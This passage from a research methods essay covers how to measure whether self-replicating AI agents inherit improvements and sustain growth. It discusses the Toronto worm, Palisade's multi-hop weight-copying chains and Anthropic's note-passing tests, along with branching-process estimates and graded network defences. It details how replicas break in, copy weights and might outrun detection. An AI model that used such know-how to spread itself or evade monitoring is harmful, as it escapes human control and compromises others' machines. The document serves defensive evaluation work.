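Researchers should take these snapshots from outside the system, for example from the server that hosts the virtual machines, because a system that can edit its own code can also change what it reports.

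The method of copying also determines which changes a replica inherits. If a replica downloads its weights from a public site instead of copying them from its parent, it gets the developer's original version, without any changes the parent made to its own weights.

The Toronto worm sometimes altered its own code during runs, including the code of copies it was about to launch, although Guan and colleagues had not instructed it to improve itself. Some copies therefore ran code that their parent had changed, but the paper's accounts of these episodes do not trace any change into later generations.

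Weights are the hardest channel to use because fine-tuning a model usually takes more memory than running it. Editing the weights directly might take less. *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too* (Willison, 2026) describes a paper by Takehi, Teoh and colleagues in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra edited Qwen3.5-0.8B, a model with under a billion parameters. Astra changed 0.016% of the weights, or about 130,000 numbers, to fix a fault that made the model reason in loops. Qwen's score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. An edit like this needn't change the size of the weight file, so a test should compare fingerprints.

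Willison also links to two critics. Matthew Honnibal, a software developer, called the paper misleading because it mixes what Astra can do by reading weights with what it can do by running code. Sean Goedecke argued that Astra took the steps a human researcher would. Neither objection matters much for replication, since a replicator can run code and doesn't need to outdo human researchers. A more important limitation is that a very strong model edited a tiny one, whereas a replicator would have to improve the model it runs on. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) studies models that edit themselves, and also tests them on a damaged copy of their own weights. Repair would be weaker evidence that a line of descendants could keep improving, because it may only restore an ability the model had before.

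Copies can also share information while they are running, which is different from inheritance. A new copy of the Toronto worm receives its parent's information about which targets remain, but passwords go into a store that all running copies can read, so a parent can use a password that its child found. To measure inheritance, researchers should disconnect a copy from any shared store before testing it.

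The Toronto run in which the researchers accidentally packaged a password file with the worm shows how much a surviving memory can matter. At 80 hours they stopped every agent process except one they had missed. It still had the passwords and shared them again, and the worm spread through the network a second time. The passwords came from the researchers' file, not from anything the worm had learned to do, so this was not an inherited improvement.

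### Anthropic's note-passing experiment

Zhou and Freeman tested the notes channel in work that Anthropic published in October 2026. Their small model, Qwen3.5-9B, set up inference successfully 45% of the time at first, and between 61% and 84% of the time when it received records from its predecessors. This suggests that even a small model can use what earlier copies have written down. Small models had made poor use of help from a larger model in the Android experiment, so this result was not guaranteed.

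These percentages alone do not show that skill builds up over generations. If an early generation scored 61% and a late one scored 84%, each generation may have added something to the notes. But if the range covers different conditions, such as types of hardware or ways of keeping records, every copy might have received the same single boost, in which case the tenth generation would do no better than the second.

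Whether chance could explain the rise from 45% to 61% depends on the number of trials. With 20 trials per figure, the 95% margin of error on the difference would be about 30 percentage points, so the rise could easily be chance. With 100 trials per figure, the margin would be about 14 points, slightly less than the 16-point difference. The rise to 84% would be hard to attribute to chance even with 20 trials, unless the researchers had picked it as the best of many results.

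The contents of the records also matter. If they include complete instructions for the same kind of machine, a copy could succeed by following them. This would be very useful to a botnet of identical TV boxes, but it would not show that the copies had become better at handling unfamiliar hardware. Notes on how to diagnose a failed installation might help on both familiar and unfamiliar hardware.

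Researchers can unintentionally improve the notes if they pass on records only from lines that succeeded. A real replicator might not have such a filter, so its notes could include wrong conclusions from failed attempts, as well as useful warnings about what not to try. Researchers should therefore report who chose the records and what happened to those from unsuccessful lines.

### Other reasons for a rising success rate

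Extra attempts can produce the same pattern as inheritance. If a model succeeds 45% of the time and learns nothing, its chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.55² ≈ 70% in two attempts, and 1 − 0.55³ ≈ 83% in three.

Both figures fall within the range for Anthropic's experiment, which shows why every generation in such a test needs the same number of attempts. The Toronto worm, for example, captured more machines by trying repeatedly, without any copy becoming more skilled. This overlap doesn't mean that extra attempts explain Anthropic's result.

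Researchers can also mistake luck for improvement if they look only at lines that survive. Suppose they start 100 lines that don't learn, and each has a 45% chance of completing each hop. About nine lines will complete three hops, because 0.45³ is about 9%. Those nine have perfect records, but their chance of completing the next hop is still 45%. Comparing their records with the founders' average would make it look as if the lines had improved.

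Later generations may also face different targets. The Toronto worm tended to capture easy machines early and leave the difficult ones for later generations, whose success rate could fall even if they were more skilled. Other machines became easier to capture once the worm had found their passwords elsewhere on the network. A graph of success by generation could therefore understate or overstate how much later generations had improved.

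### Giving founders and descendants the same tasks

A fairer test would save snapshots of the founder and a sample of its descendants, then give them all the same tasks. The researchers should choose these tasks before the run and keep them out of the network where the line spreads, so that neither the founder nor its descendants have seen them. Some tasks should involve hardware that the line has already encountered and others hardware that it hasn't, to distinguish a remembered solution from a more general skill.

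The researchers should give every snapshot the same hardware, time limit and number of attempts. After each task, they should restore the snapshot to its original state so that it doesn't learn from the test. Since the aim is to compare skill, not speed, they can run these tests on fast machines even if the replicas normally run on slow ones.

The researchers should then repeat the tasks with the memory erased or exchanged between lines. Erasing it removes the inherited notes and logs but leaves the code, settings, prompts and weights. Exchanging it shows whether the notes help agents from other lines. The scores below are invented.

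| Version tested | Success rate | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|---|
| Founder with its original memory | 45% | The starting point |
| Descendant with its memory intact | 70% | A total gain of 25 points |
| Descendant with its memory erased | 50% | Changes outside the memory account for about 5 points |
| Descendant with another line's memory | 65% | Most of the benefit does not depend on the line's own notes |
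| Founder with the descendant's memory | 66% | The notes help even without the descendant's other changes |

In this example the descendants inherited something useful, mostly through their notes. If the score had stayed at 70% after the researchers erased the memory, they would have needed to look for the source of the gain in the code, settings, prompts or weights, which they could do by moving these into the founder one at a time. The separate effects may not add up to the total gain because, for example, a note about a new tool is useless to a founder that doesn't have the tool.

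Researchers should sample descendants from all the working copies in a generation, including those that never made a copy, and report every line that died out. The experiment needs several lines that start from identical founders, because testing one successful descendant hundreds of times would give a precise estimate for that descendant but show little about whether lines usually improve.

Such a test is practical if the improvement is large. With independent runs, an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 45% to 70% requires about 57 runs of each version. The same chance of detecting a rise from 45% to 55% requires almost 390 runs of each. Using the same tasks for each version can reduce these numbers because some of the variation comes from differences between tasks.

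### Separating selection from transmission

Even when every score comes from the same tasks, average ability can rise in two ways. More capable agents may make more copies, or copies may be more capable than their parents. The Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 and which biologists use to study evolution, splits the change between them:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w × Δz) / w̄.

Here *z* is a parent's ability, measured by its success rate on the common tasks, and *w* is the number of working copies it makes. For each parent, Δz is the average ability of its copies minus its own ability. A bar over a letter means an average, so w̄ is the average number of copies per parent, and Δz̄ is the average ability of all the copies minus the average ability of all the parents. E means an average over the parents. Cov(w, z) is the covariance, the average of (w − w̄) × (z − z̄), which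 is positive when more capable parents tend to make more copies.

The term with the covariance measures selection. The other measures transmission, the change between parents and their own copies, with each parent counted in proportion to the number of copies it makes. Here is an invented example with four parents:

| Parent | Ability | Working copies | Average ability of its copies |
|---|---|---|---|
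| A | 30% | 0 | None |
| B | 40% | 1 | 38% |
| C | 50% | 1 | 48% |
| D | 60% | 2 | 57% |

The parents average 45%, and the four copies average 50%. Each parent makes one copy on average, so w̄ is 1. B and C each made exactly the average number of copies and add nothing to the covariance. In percentage points, the calculation is

selection = [(0 − 1) × (30 − 45) + (2 − 1) × (60 − 45)] / 4 = +7.5

transmission = [1 × (−2) + 1 × (−2) + 2 × (−3)] / 4 = −2.5

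total change = 7.5 − 2.5 = +5.

Average ability rose by five points even though the copies were less capable than their parents in every line that continued. A researcher who looked only at the averages might credit the inherited notes for the rise, when copying was making the agents worse. The rise would probably not last, because selection can offset the losses from copying only while the agents differ, and there may be few differences left once nearly all of them descend from D.

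The example also shows why researchers should test parents that make no copies. If they left out A, the parents' average would rise to 50% and the change would disappear.

The equation doesn't identify causes. D may have made two copies because it was more capable, or because it happened to land beside two easy targets. Assigning agents to starting positions at random would help separate these explanations. Researchers should also measure ability and count copies in separate runs. Otherwise, an agent that got lucky would appear both highly capable and good at reproducing, and its copies would appear to have lost an ability that it never had.

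If all the founders are identical, selection between them has no differences to act on, so it cannot change average ability. Any real change between the founders and their first copies is then due to transmission, although the equation doesn't show which channel carried it. The tests with erased and exchanged memory can help identify the channel.

### When inheritance makes copies worse

Parents can pass on mistakes as well as discoveries. The Toronto worm failed to identify a machine's weakness in 169 attempts, and in 76 of them the main cause was that the model had imagined a flaw in a web service. If an agent recorded a guess like this as a fact, its copies might waste time on it too. A true note can also become false on a new machine. The Toronto harness records lasting hints about the environment, for example that a target has no internet access and that the agent should stop trying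 to download software. A copy that kept this hint on a machine with internet access might never try a method that would work.

Researchers could measure how errors spread by planting a harmless false note and a true one of similar length in the founder's memory. They would then count how many copies in each generation still had each note, how many acted on it, and how many corrected the false one. If a lineage removes false notes and keeps true ones, it is doing more than copying text.

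Inherited memory can also become too long. Suppose a model has a context window of 32,000 tokens and each generation adds 4,000 tokens of notes. If the harness gives the model all its notes, they will fill the window after eight generations and leave no room for the task. The Toronto harness compresses older observations to save space, but a summary can leave out a detail that a later copy needs. A test should therefore record the length of the inherited notes and how much of them the model actually receives.

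If a descendant scores higher with its memory erased than with it intact, the memory is hurting its performance. Researchers can test whether length is the problem by replacing the notes in memory with irrelevant text of the same length. If the score stays just as low, the notes are probably too long. If it rises, their content is probably the problem.

Weights can also deteriorate. A parent may install a more compressed version of its model to fit on a smaller machine. If that copy later transfers its own weights to a larger machine, the next copy will still have the compressed version. It could recover the lost precision only by getting the original weights from somewhere else.

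Instructions can gradually disappear if each parent rewrites the prompt for its copies. If each instruction has a 95% chance of surviving each hop, about 60% of the instructions will remain after ten hops. Forwarding the exact prompt, as Palisade Research's agents did, avoids this loss as long as the harness doesn't cut the text to save space.

The effect of losing an instruction depends on which one is lost. A copy that loses its goal may stop replicating, while one that loses a rule about which machines to leave alone may spread faster. Losing that rule would look like a useful inherited change if researchers counted only successful copies. They should therefore score how well each generation follows its original limits separately from how well it replicates.

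## Do the copies go on to make copies?

A replica can inherit every useful change its parent made and still make no copies. It may be unable to reach any vulnerable machines, or its parent may have left out a file that the replica needs only when it tries to copy itself. One working replica shows that a system can replicate once, but researchers have to follow that replica and count the copies it makes to learn whether replication continues.

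The standard measure is the reproduction number, R, the average number of working replicas that one replica makes before it stops or someone removes it. The population tends to grow if R is above 1, and it dies out if R is below 1 because each generation is smaller on average than the last.

R measures growth, while depth is the number of generations a line reaches. If each replica made exactly one copy and then stopped, the line could reach generation fifty with only one replica active at a time. A system that made fifty copies, none of which could reproduce, would stop at generation one. The Toronto worm's longest chains reached seven generations, but that figure alone doesn't show how fast the worm was multiplying.

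R also doesn't measure how quickly replicas copy themselves. An R of 1.8 means fast growth if replicas make their copies within a day and slow growth if they take a month, so researchers should also report the typical time between when a replica starts running and when its copies do.

### Palisade's chain tests

Air and colleagues followed their agents beyond the first hop in two experiments. In the first, each time Qwen3.5-122B-A10B replicated successfully, they saved the target container exactly as the agent had left it. They then restarted the saved replica as the attacker against a new target with a different weakness. They did the same with the successful replicas from the second hop to run a third.

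| Hop | Runs without refusal | Full control | Second agent started | Weights copied | Server started | Working replica | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 47 | 30 | 15 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 19% |
| Second | 114 | 107 | 57 | 22 | 14 | 10 | 9% |
| Third | 94 | 90 | 29 | 16 | 12 | 6 | 6% |

The second and third rates apply only to replicas whose parent succeeded. In most runs, the researchers' software also restarted the replica and launched its agent, so the replicas did not have to do this themselves. Within those limits, the results show that copies, and copies of copies, could break into a new machine and replicate again. The 95% confidence intervals run from about 5% to 15% for the second hop and 3% to 13% for the third, so the two rates may not really differ.

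Air and colleagues conclude that replicas mostly retained the original agent's capabilities. The break-in results support this, since the replicas gained full control in at least 94% of runs, compared with 64% at the first hop. But the share of controlled machines that ended up with a working replica fell from 30% to 9% and then 7%. The copies may have been set up less well than the original, or the later targets may have been harder to install on. The last milestone may also have been stricter, because its definition for chain runs includes launching the next agent. The published results don't include runs of the original system against the second and third targets, which would help separate these explanations.

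The second-hop runs may also share a small number of parents. Only nine first-hop runs in the table succeeded. If all the saved parents came from those runs, the 114 second-hop runs restarted at most nine different replicas, an average of at least 12 times each. A replica with a badly configured model server could fail every time, so the runs are not fully independent and the confidence intervals are too narrow.

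Air and colleagues also tried a version in which the copying agent itself launched the next attacker on the new machine. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B produced a working replica in 2 of 32 runs and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in 1 of 16, about 6% each. The researchers describe these rates as close to the 19% and 13% for the standard first hop. With so few runs, the gaps could be due to chance, but the results don't show that the rates are the same.

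The second experiment used four cloud machines without containers, in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. The researchers started Qwen3.6-27B on the Canadian machine with a single prompt and did not intervene again. The agent broke into the American machine, copied its own weights and harness there, forwarded the prompt and launched the copy. That copy did the same to the Finnish machine, and the Finnish copy did the same to the Indian one. Each target had a different weakness. The three hops took 2 hours 41 minutes, averaging about 54 minutes each.

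This chain shows that a fairly small open-weight model can make three hops in a row on separate machines, with each copy launching the next. But one reported chain isn't enough to estimate a success rate, and Air and colleagues don't say how many they attempted. If every hop succeeded 33% of the time, as Qwen3.6-27B's first hop did in containers, about one in 27 attempts would complete all three.

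The researchers had also given the next target the same name at every hop, so one prompt worked throughout. Each machine had only one target, so no replica could make more than one copy. The experiment could therefore measure how many hops the chain completed, but not how the copies would multiply if each could make several. The researchers stopped the experiment after the third hop, with a copy running in India, and did not test whether that copy could reproduce.

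### What retries do to a small chance

The container results allow a rough estimate for a chain in which Qwen3.5-122B-A10B gets one attempt at each hop and no help in between:

9/47 × 10/114 × 6/94 ≈ 0.1%,

or about one chain in 930. Multiplying is reasonable here because the later rates come from runs that started with a successful parent, although it assumes that the saved parents were typical. Counting refusals as failures would lower the estimate to about one in 11,000, mostly because of the many refusals at the third hop.

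A replicator would probably try again after a failure. If each attempt at a hop independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, as with pass@10.

| Attempts allowed at each hop | First hop | Second hop | Third hop | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 9% | 6% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 65% | 37% | 28% | 7% |
| 10 | 88% | 60% | 48% | 26% |
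| 20 | 99% | 84% | 73% | 61% |

Allowing twenty attempts per hop raises the chance of success from one in 930 to better than even. Those attempts could take most of a day for each hop, since Air and colleagues put a single replication at 30 to 60 minutes. Retries help much less when a failure has a lasting cause. For example, a replica that lacks the disk space to prepare a copy will probably still lack it on later attempts.

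The table also assumes that each replica stops after its first success. A replica that keeps going could make several copies, any of which might make further copies.

### How a growing line can die out

Mathematicians describe this situation with a branching process, a model in which each individual produces a random number of offspring, which then reproduce in the same way. Francis Galton and Henry Watson studied the best-known version in the 1870s to explain why surnames disappear.

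Suppose that every replica makes *n* attempts to copy itself and each attempt succeeds with probability *p*. The reproduction number is then

R = np.

If a replica makes *n* = 20 attempts and each succeeds with probability *p* = 0.09, roughly the rate at Palisade's second hop, then R, the expected number of successful copies per replica, is 1.8. At this success rate, a replica needs at least 12 attempts to bring R above 1. At a 6% success rate, it needs at least 17.

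Even when R is well above 1, bad luck can end a line while it is still small. Let *q* be the probability that a line starting from one replica eventually dies out. For this to happen, every attempt must either fail, with probability 1 − *p*, or produce a copy whose own line dies out, with probability *pq*. The founder makes *n* independent attempts, so

q = (1 − p + pq)ⁿ.

One solution is always *q* = 1. When R is above 1, there is also a smaller solution, which is the extinction probability. We can find it by putting *q* = 0 into the right-hand side, putting the answer back in, and repeating. For *p* = 0.09 and *n* = 20, the answers are 0.15, 0.20, 0.23 and so on, settling at about 0.24. The first answer is the chance that the founder makes no copies, and the second is the chance that the line has ended by the second generation. Most of the extinction risk therefore comes at the start. Releasing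 three separate founders would reduce the chance of total extinction to 0.24³, or between 1% and 2%.

The effect is stronger when R is only just above 1. *Reachability, Not Observation* (2026) simulated agents that each make eight requests to start another agent, each with a fixed chance of approval. When R was 0.9, no population reached 100,000 agents. When R was 1.1, the average agent more than replaced itself, but only 21% of populations reached that size, which matches the branching model.

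This contradicts *AgentWorm*, which projects how a self-spreading prompt would move through a network of agents and states that any R₀ above 1 "guarantees" an exponential outbreak. The error is small in that study, because its R₀ counts new infections per cycle of interaction, not over the life of an infection. The projection assumes that operators clear 5% of infections per cycle, so an infection lasts 20 cycles on average. At one new infection per cycle, each infection causes about 20 others while there are still plenty of uninfected agents, and the chance of early extinction is only a few per cent. This R₀ therefore can't be compared directly with a lifetime reproduction number.

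### Where the assumptions fail

The formula treats every replica and every attempt alike. *EVOMAL* (2026), which studies malicious skills that coding agents add to their own skill libraries, states this assumption for its own model, in which every infected skill has the same probabilities in every round. It presents the model as an approximation for the early phase of spread only.

Real replicas may differ greatly in their ability to reproduce. Suppose that half of all replicas have a faulty installation and can never reproduce, while the other half succeed in 18% of attempts. The average is still 9% and R is still 1.8, but the probability of extinction rises from 24% to 62%, because the founder has an even chance of being unable to reproduce. The average alone can't show how likely a line is to survive, so researchers should publish the number of copies that each replica made.

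Targets also differ, as they did in the Toronto network. Twenty attempts on one nearly invulnerable machine are worth far less than one attempt on each of twenty ordinary machines.

Attempts by different replicas also affect each other. The Toronto worm's successes tended to cluster because of shared passwords, and because copies reserved their targets, one copy's choice limited what the others could attack. If several copies retried the same difficult machine, the one that got in would be credited with an offspring that resulted partly from the whole group's repeated attempts.

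Guan and colleagues explain that in the main Toronto runs, each copy sent its requests to the model through its parent, which passed them up the chain to the first machine. Losing one machine could therefore cut off all the copies descended from it, whereas the simple model assumes that each replica survives or fails separately.

Replicas can also differ in whether they run their own model or depend on one running elsewhere. In the separate installation test on the Toronto network's five GPU machines, the agent set up the model and launched a copy that used it in 69% of 32 attempts. It launched a copy in 94% of attempts when the copy could use a model elsewhere. A line of mostly dependent copies might spread widely and then fail when the few machines running the model went offline. Researchers should calculate a second reproduction number for copies that run their own model, counting how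 many further copies of that kind each one leads to, directly or through dependent copies.

### Why a finished family tree hides growth

After a run, it is tempting to estimate R by drawing the full propagation tree and averaging the number of copies per replica. With one founder, this always gives a number below 1. Every replica except the founder has exactly one parent, so a tree with *N* members, including the founder, contains *N* − 1 acts of copying. The average is

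(N − 1) / N.

One published Toronto run captured 27 machines. Including the starting machine, the tree has 28 members, so the average number of copies per member is 27/28, or 0.96. A run that captured 12 machines would average 12/13, or 0.92. The average depends only on the size of the tree, so a tree that grew explosively until it ran out of machines would have the same average as one that grew slowly to the same size.

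A better estimate uses replicas from early generations, when there were still plenty of targets. Here is an invented run:

| Generation | Replicas | Copies they made | Copies per replica |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 7 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 7 | 8 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 8 | 5 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The whole tree has 27 members and 26 acts of copying, an average of 0.96 copies per member. The seven members in generations 0 to 2 made 13 copies, which gives an early R of about 1.9. Researchers should choose the cut-off generation before they see the results, since otherwise they could pick the one that gives the answer they want.

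The average must also include runs in which the founder made no copies. In the model with R = 1.8, about 15% of founders make none, and leaving them out raises the average to 2.1. A team that publishes only its impressive trees will therefore overestimate growth, even if it analyses each tree correctly.

If the true R is 1.8 and all replicas are alike, following about 20 of them gives an 80% chance of showing that R is above 1. If half are sterile, as in the earlier example, the same chance requires following nearly 60. The replicas should come from many separate runs, because those in one run share a network and often share information.

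### Running out of targets and time

Counting from early generations solves only part of the problem, because a replica needs enough time to reproduce before its copies can be counted. A copy that started on the sixth day of a seven-day Toronto run might have made three copies if the run had continued, but it appears in the tree with none. Treating such copies as failures makes the estimate of R too low.

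Complete follow-up means observing every replica in the estimate for the same length of time. Researchers could count the copies each replica makes in its first 48 hours and leave out replicas that started less than 48 hours before the run ended. They should choose which replicas to leave out by starting time alone, because keeping a late replica that reproduced quickly while dropping others of the same age would bias the result upwards. Replicas that crash stay in the count, because crashing is one way a line can end. If replicas often reproduce after 48 hours, the result is a lower bound on lifetime R, and a longer run would be better.

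Limits on depth cause a similar problem. *AgentWorm* followed each chain for at most five hops, and chains that began with a web page averaged 4.1. Any chain still going at the fifth hop might have continued, so the average partly depends on the five-hop limit. *EVOMAL* acknowledges that its five rounds can be too few to show whether an infection will die out or fill the library.

A small network can also make a successful replicator look as if it is failing. Suppose replicas choose machines at random and waste any attempt on a machine the line already holds. If R starts at 1.8, it falls to 1 once the line holds 44% of the machines, or about 15 on a network of 33, even though the replicas are as capable as before. The remaining machines are also likely to be harder to capture. Researchers can reduce this effect by adding fresh targets during the run, or by measuring R only until the line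 holds a small share of the network, such as a tenth.

In a branching process with R above 1 and no shortage of targets, the average number of new captures per day should rise as the population grows. Guan and colleagues instead describe the Toronto worm's growth as linear at first and then slowing. One possible reason is that the copies shared a pool of GPUs that could handle only about ten requests at a time for each run. Twenty copies would then have had little more computing time in total than ten. A worm that ran its model on captured GPUs would add computing power as it spread, so its growth might accelerate, though it could start more slowly if it had only one GPU.

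Palisade's online simulator, by contrast, assumes that targets never run out. The Decoder reports that in one scenario, Claude Opus produced 13,000 replicas within twelve hours. Palisade describes this as an upper limit because the targets were easy and pre-selected. Roughly that many replicas would result if every copy made an attempt every 45 minutes and succeeded 81% of the time, since twelve hours allows 16 rounds of attempts and 1.81¹⁶ is about 13,000.

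But 81% is Opus 4.6's rate for installing Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, not for copying itself. If the original Opus agent still succeeded 81% of the time and its Qwen copies succeeded 9% of the time, the rate at Palisade's second hop, the same 16 rounds would produce about 27 replicas on average.

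## How should a test include active defences?

The reproduction number depends on how long each replica lasts, and in the 2026 experiments nobody tried to remove the replicas. Palisade's targets had no defensive layers. Air and colleagues note that real servers would usually limit repeated requests and run software that watches each machine for suspicious behaviour. Guan and colleagues used a flat network, on which every machine could connect to every other, and they call this a worst case. The Android devices in Anthropic's experiment needed no password.

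### Were the test networks too soft?

Security practitioners have criticised the experiments for this. Landymore's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* quotes Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security (attacking systems to find their weaknesses), as saying that Palisade's environments were "like soft jelly in many cases". He thought the research valuable, but expected much less alarming results on a company network with even moderate monitoring. In Qubit's *Sikerült megfigyelni, ahogy az AI biztonsági réseket kihasználva másolja le és többszörözi* (2026), Michał Woźniak, an independent security expert, found the study interesting but saw no realistic danger yet to banks or well-secured companies, because the researchers had planted the weaknesses themselves.

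The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) reports that Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, thinks the set-up of Anthropic's experiments was engineered to succeed and involved no self-replication, hacking or agency. He is right that connecting to an open port takes no hacking and that GLM-5.2 did not copy itself. But the set-up did not guarantee success, since the other open-weight models failed unless GLM-5.2 directed them.

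O'Reilly also argued that a replicator would be easy to notice because it has to send 100 gigabytes or more through the network for every new machine. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B's weights take up 119 gigabytes, or 952 gigabits. On an office network that carries one gigabit a second, copying them would take at least

952 / 1 = 952 seconds, or about 16 minutes,

and would use the whole connection. This is conspicuous, and an automatic system that cut the machine off within five minutes would stop the copy from finishing. A person who looked at the alert the next morning would be too late.

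The argument is weaker for replicators that don't have to send model weights. The Toronto worm's copies could use a model running elsewhere, and an API-based replicator has no weights to send. The size of the transfer therefore helps defenders mainly against weight-based replicators, and only if a person or an automated system is monitoring the network and can act quickly.

The researchers mostly accept that their networks were easy to attack. Air and colleagues say their main contribution is the copying that follows a break-in, rather than the break-in itself. According to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, they also argue that the trend matters more than the current limits, since success rates rose sharply within a year. This improvement is a reason to repeat the tests often, but it doesn't show how well defences would work, because Palisade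 measured it on undefended machines.

Air and colleagues also argue, more directly, that an alert about a large model transfer or a new inference server may not indicate an intrusion, because both are routine at organisations that work with AI. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes, whereas companies take a median of ten days to detect an intrusion, according to figures they cite from the security company Mandiant. If the Toronto worm were a typical intrusion, more than half of its seven-day runs would have ended before anyone noticed it.

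But the worm was probably not typical. Across the 15 runs, about 600 of its attempts to take over a machine failed, or roughly 40 in each run. Forrester's *Autonomous Malware Is No Longer Theoretical* points out that modern security tools could detect failed attempts, and judges that this version of the worm would probably have been easy to find on a working network. If each failure had only a 5% chance of raising an alert, independently of the others, the chance of at least one alert in a run would be

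1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 87%.

The 5% is a guess, and any other number would be too. Whether defenders would have caught the worm depends on the particular worm and defences, and researchers can find out by running one against the other.

### Four levels of defence

A graded test runs the same system against increasingly strong defences. The weights, harness, hardware, starting point and time limit stay the same, and each level keeps the protections from the level before.

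| Condition | What it adds | What a drop in replication would show |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | Nothing | This is the baseline, comparable with the published tests |
| Static hardening | Patches, segmentation and least privilege, all in place before the run | How far the system depends on neglected machines |
| Automated response | Software that detects suspicious activity and isolates the machine | Whether the system can copy itself faster than software reacts |
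| Human responders | People who investigate, remove copies, change passwords and close the route the system used | Whether the system can survive opponents who adapt to it |

Only the last two conditions include active defence, meaning detection and response during the run. Researchers should keep static hardening separate because it lowers the chance that an attempt succeeds, while active defence mostly limits how many attempts a replica can make.

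The hardened network should have some weaknesses, because a system that faces none will fail and the researchers will learn very little. They will learn more by copying how organisations really behave. For example, they could patch every flaw that has been public for at least 30 days and leave newer ones open. They could also announce a new flaw during the run and patch it after a fixed delay. The delay matters because, according to Guan and colleagues, their prototype can exploit a newly published flaw within hours.

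Segmentation divides a network into parts and restricts the connections between them. A flat network of 33 machines has 33 × 32 = 1,056 possible routes from one machine to another. If the owner splits the network into three groups of 11 and blocks all traffic between them, 330 routes remain, a reduction of 69%. Real organisations have to leave some connections open, so the reduction would be smaller. Guan and colleagues expect that even basic segmentation would substantially limit their worm's reach, but they did not test it.

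Least privilege means giving each account and program only the access it needs. It should help against a system that collects passwords, as the Toronto worm did, because each stolen password then opens fewer machines. Researchers should test patches, segmentation and least privilege both separately and together, since an organisation with old equipment may be unable to patch it. Forrester considers patching alone inadequate for this reason.

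Defenders could also use the attacking system to harden the network. Guan and colleagues suggest adapting their worm to find and patch vulnerabilities. On average, the worm correctly identified the weakness in 31.3 of the 33 machines. If the owner had run it first and fixed everything it found, fewer than two machines would have kept their planted weakness. This calculation is optimistic because it assumes the owner could fix each weakness in time, and many organisations already know about more flaws than they have staff to repair.

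### Fixing the defenders' side in advance

The result of a test with defenders depends on the skill of two teams. If the researchers adjust the defences after seeing how the replicator behaves, they can produce almost any outcome. Before the first run, they should therefore write down the detection rules, the defenders' knowledge, the number of people on duty, the response times and what responders may do without asking permission.

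What the defenders know in advance probably matters most. Defenders who know that an AI system will try to copy 119 gigabytes to a GPU server only have to wait for a large transfer. Most real defenders would see an unexplained alert among many others. Testers could tell the defenders that they are protecting a company for several weeks, but not when an attack will begin or what kind it will be. Some weeks should contain a conventional worm, and some no attack. Running a separate version of the test with defenders who have studied the system would show how much this knowledge helps.

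Defenders also learn from earlier runs. A team that has removed the system once will recognise it next time, and a team that has seen the undefended version of a network before defending it would have an unfair advantage. Researchers should use several teams, vary the order of the conditions and give each team a network it has not seen.

Human responders are expensive. The 15 Toronto runs lasted seven days each, so keeping one responder on duty throughout would take

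15 × 7 × 24 = 2,520 hours,

or 63 working weeks of 40 hours. A cheaper plan is to use people in a few runs, measure how long they take to respond, and then run many more tests in which software acts after delays drawn from those measurements. The software would not invent new responses as people do, so the runs with people are still necessary.

The detection rules can use signals that researchers have already published. Air and colleagues list large file transfers, unusual GPU use, new inference processes and network scanning. Guan and colleagues report that their prototype leaves consistent traces, including newly installed login keys, passwords reused across machines, and regular connections to a controller. They warn that it leaves these traces because they deliberately gave it no ability to hide. Testing such a prototype against active defences would therefore give optimistic detection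 times, and researchers should say so beside the result.

Forrester also recommends deception technology, such as decoy machines that imitate real ones. Employees have no reason to log in to a decoy, so a connection to one is a fairly reliable sign of an intruder. Decoys would also waste a replicator's time. A replicator that needs hundreds of model calls for each target loses much more by attacking a decoy than a conventional worm does.

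### Counting false alarms

A defence that isolates every machine with a busy GPU would stop most weight-based replicators, but it would also stop the company's own work. The test network therefore needs ordinary activity, such as backups, software updates, people downloading models and researchers training them. On an idle network, any large transfer would come from the replicator, and detection would look far too easy.

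Suppose a company has 2,000 large transfers a day and one of them is a replica copying its weights. A detector that recognises the replica 95% of the time and flags 1% of ordinary transfers would produce about 20 false alarms and 0.95 correct ones a day on average. Fewer than one alarm in twenty would be real. If each alarm takes half an hour to investigate, the false ones alone would take ten hours of work a day. Automatic isolation would be faster, but it would cut off about 20 ordinary transfers a day, and the company would soon switch it off.

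Researchers can count false alarms most easily in runs with no replicator, because every alarm is then false. They should report the number of false alarms per day, the staff time spent handling them and how long legitimate machines were offline. Two defences that remove the same number of replicas may differ greatly in how much they disrupt the people using the network.

### What to measure

Air and colleagues' milestones record how far an attacker gets. A defended test also has to record what happens to replicas after they start.

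| Outcome | Definition |
|---|---|
| Time to detection | Time from the start of a replica to the first correct alarm about it |
| Share removed | Replicas that defenders removed, divided by all replicas that ever started |
| Survival of independent inference | Replicas that can still run their own model after the removals |
| Recovery | Working replicas a fixed time after a removal, compared with the number just before it |
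| Reproduction number | Average number of working copies per replica, separately for each condition |

For all of these, researchers need an independent count of replicas from the server that hosts the virtual machines, because the defenders' records may miss some. A team that found and removed ten replicas might report complete success while five others continued running. The defenders should not see the independent count during the run.

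Some replicas will still be undetected when the run ends. Leaving them out of the results would make detection look faster than it was, because they are the ones that are slow to detect. Researchers should report them as lasting at least until the end of the run, and give the share of replicas detected within an hour, a day and a week.

The damage from removing a replica depends on how much other replicas rely on it. If many weaker machines use a model running on one captured GPU machine, taking that machine offline may leave them all without a model, while cleaning a hundred of the weaker machines could leave the model running. The test should therefore check which remaining replicas can still work independently after each removal.

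Recovery needs its own measure because a partial clean-up may only delay the growth. Suppose that defenders remove 90% of a large population once and then stop, and that the survivors still have a reproduction number of 1.8. The population returns to its former size after

ln 10 / ln 1.8 ≈ 3.9 generations.

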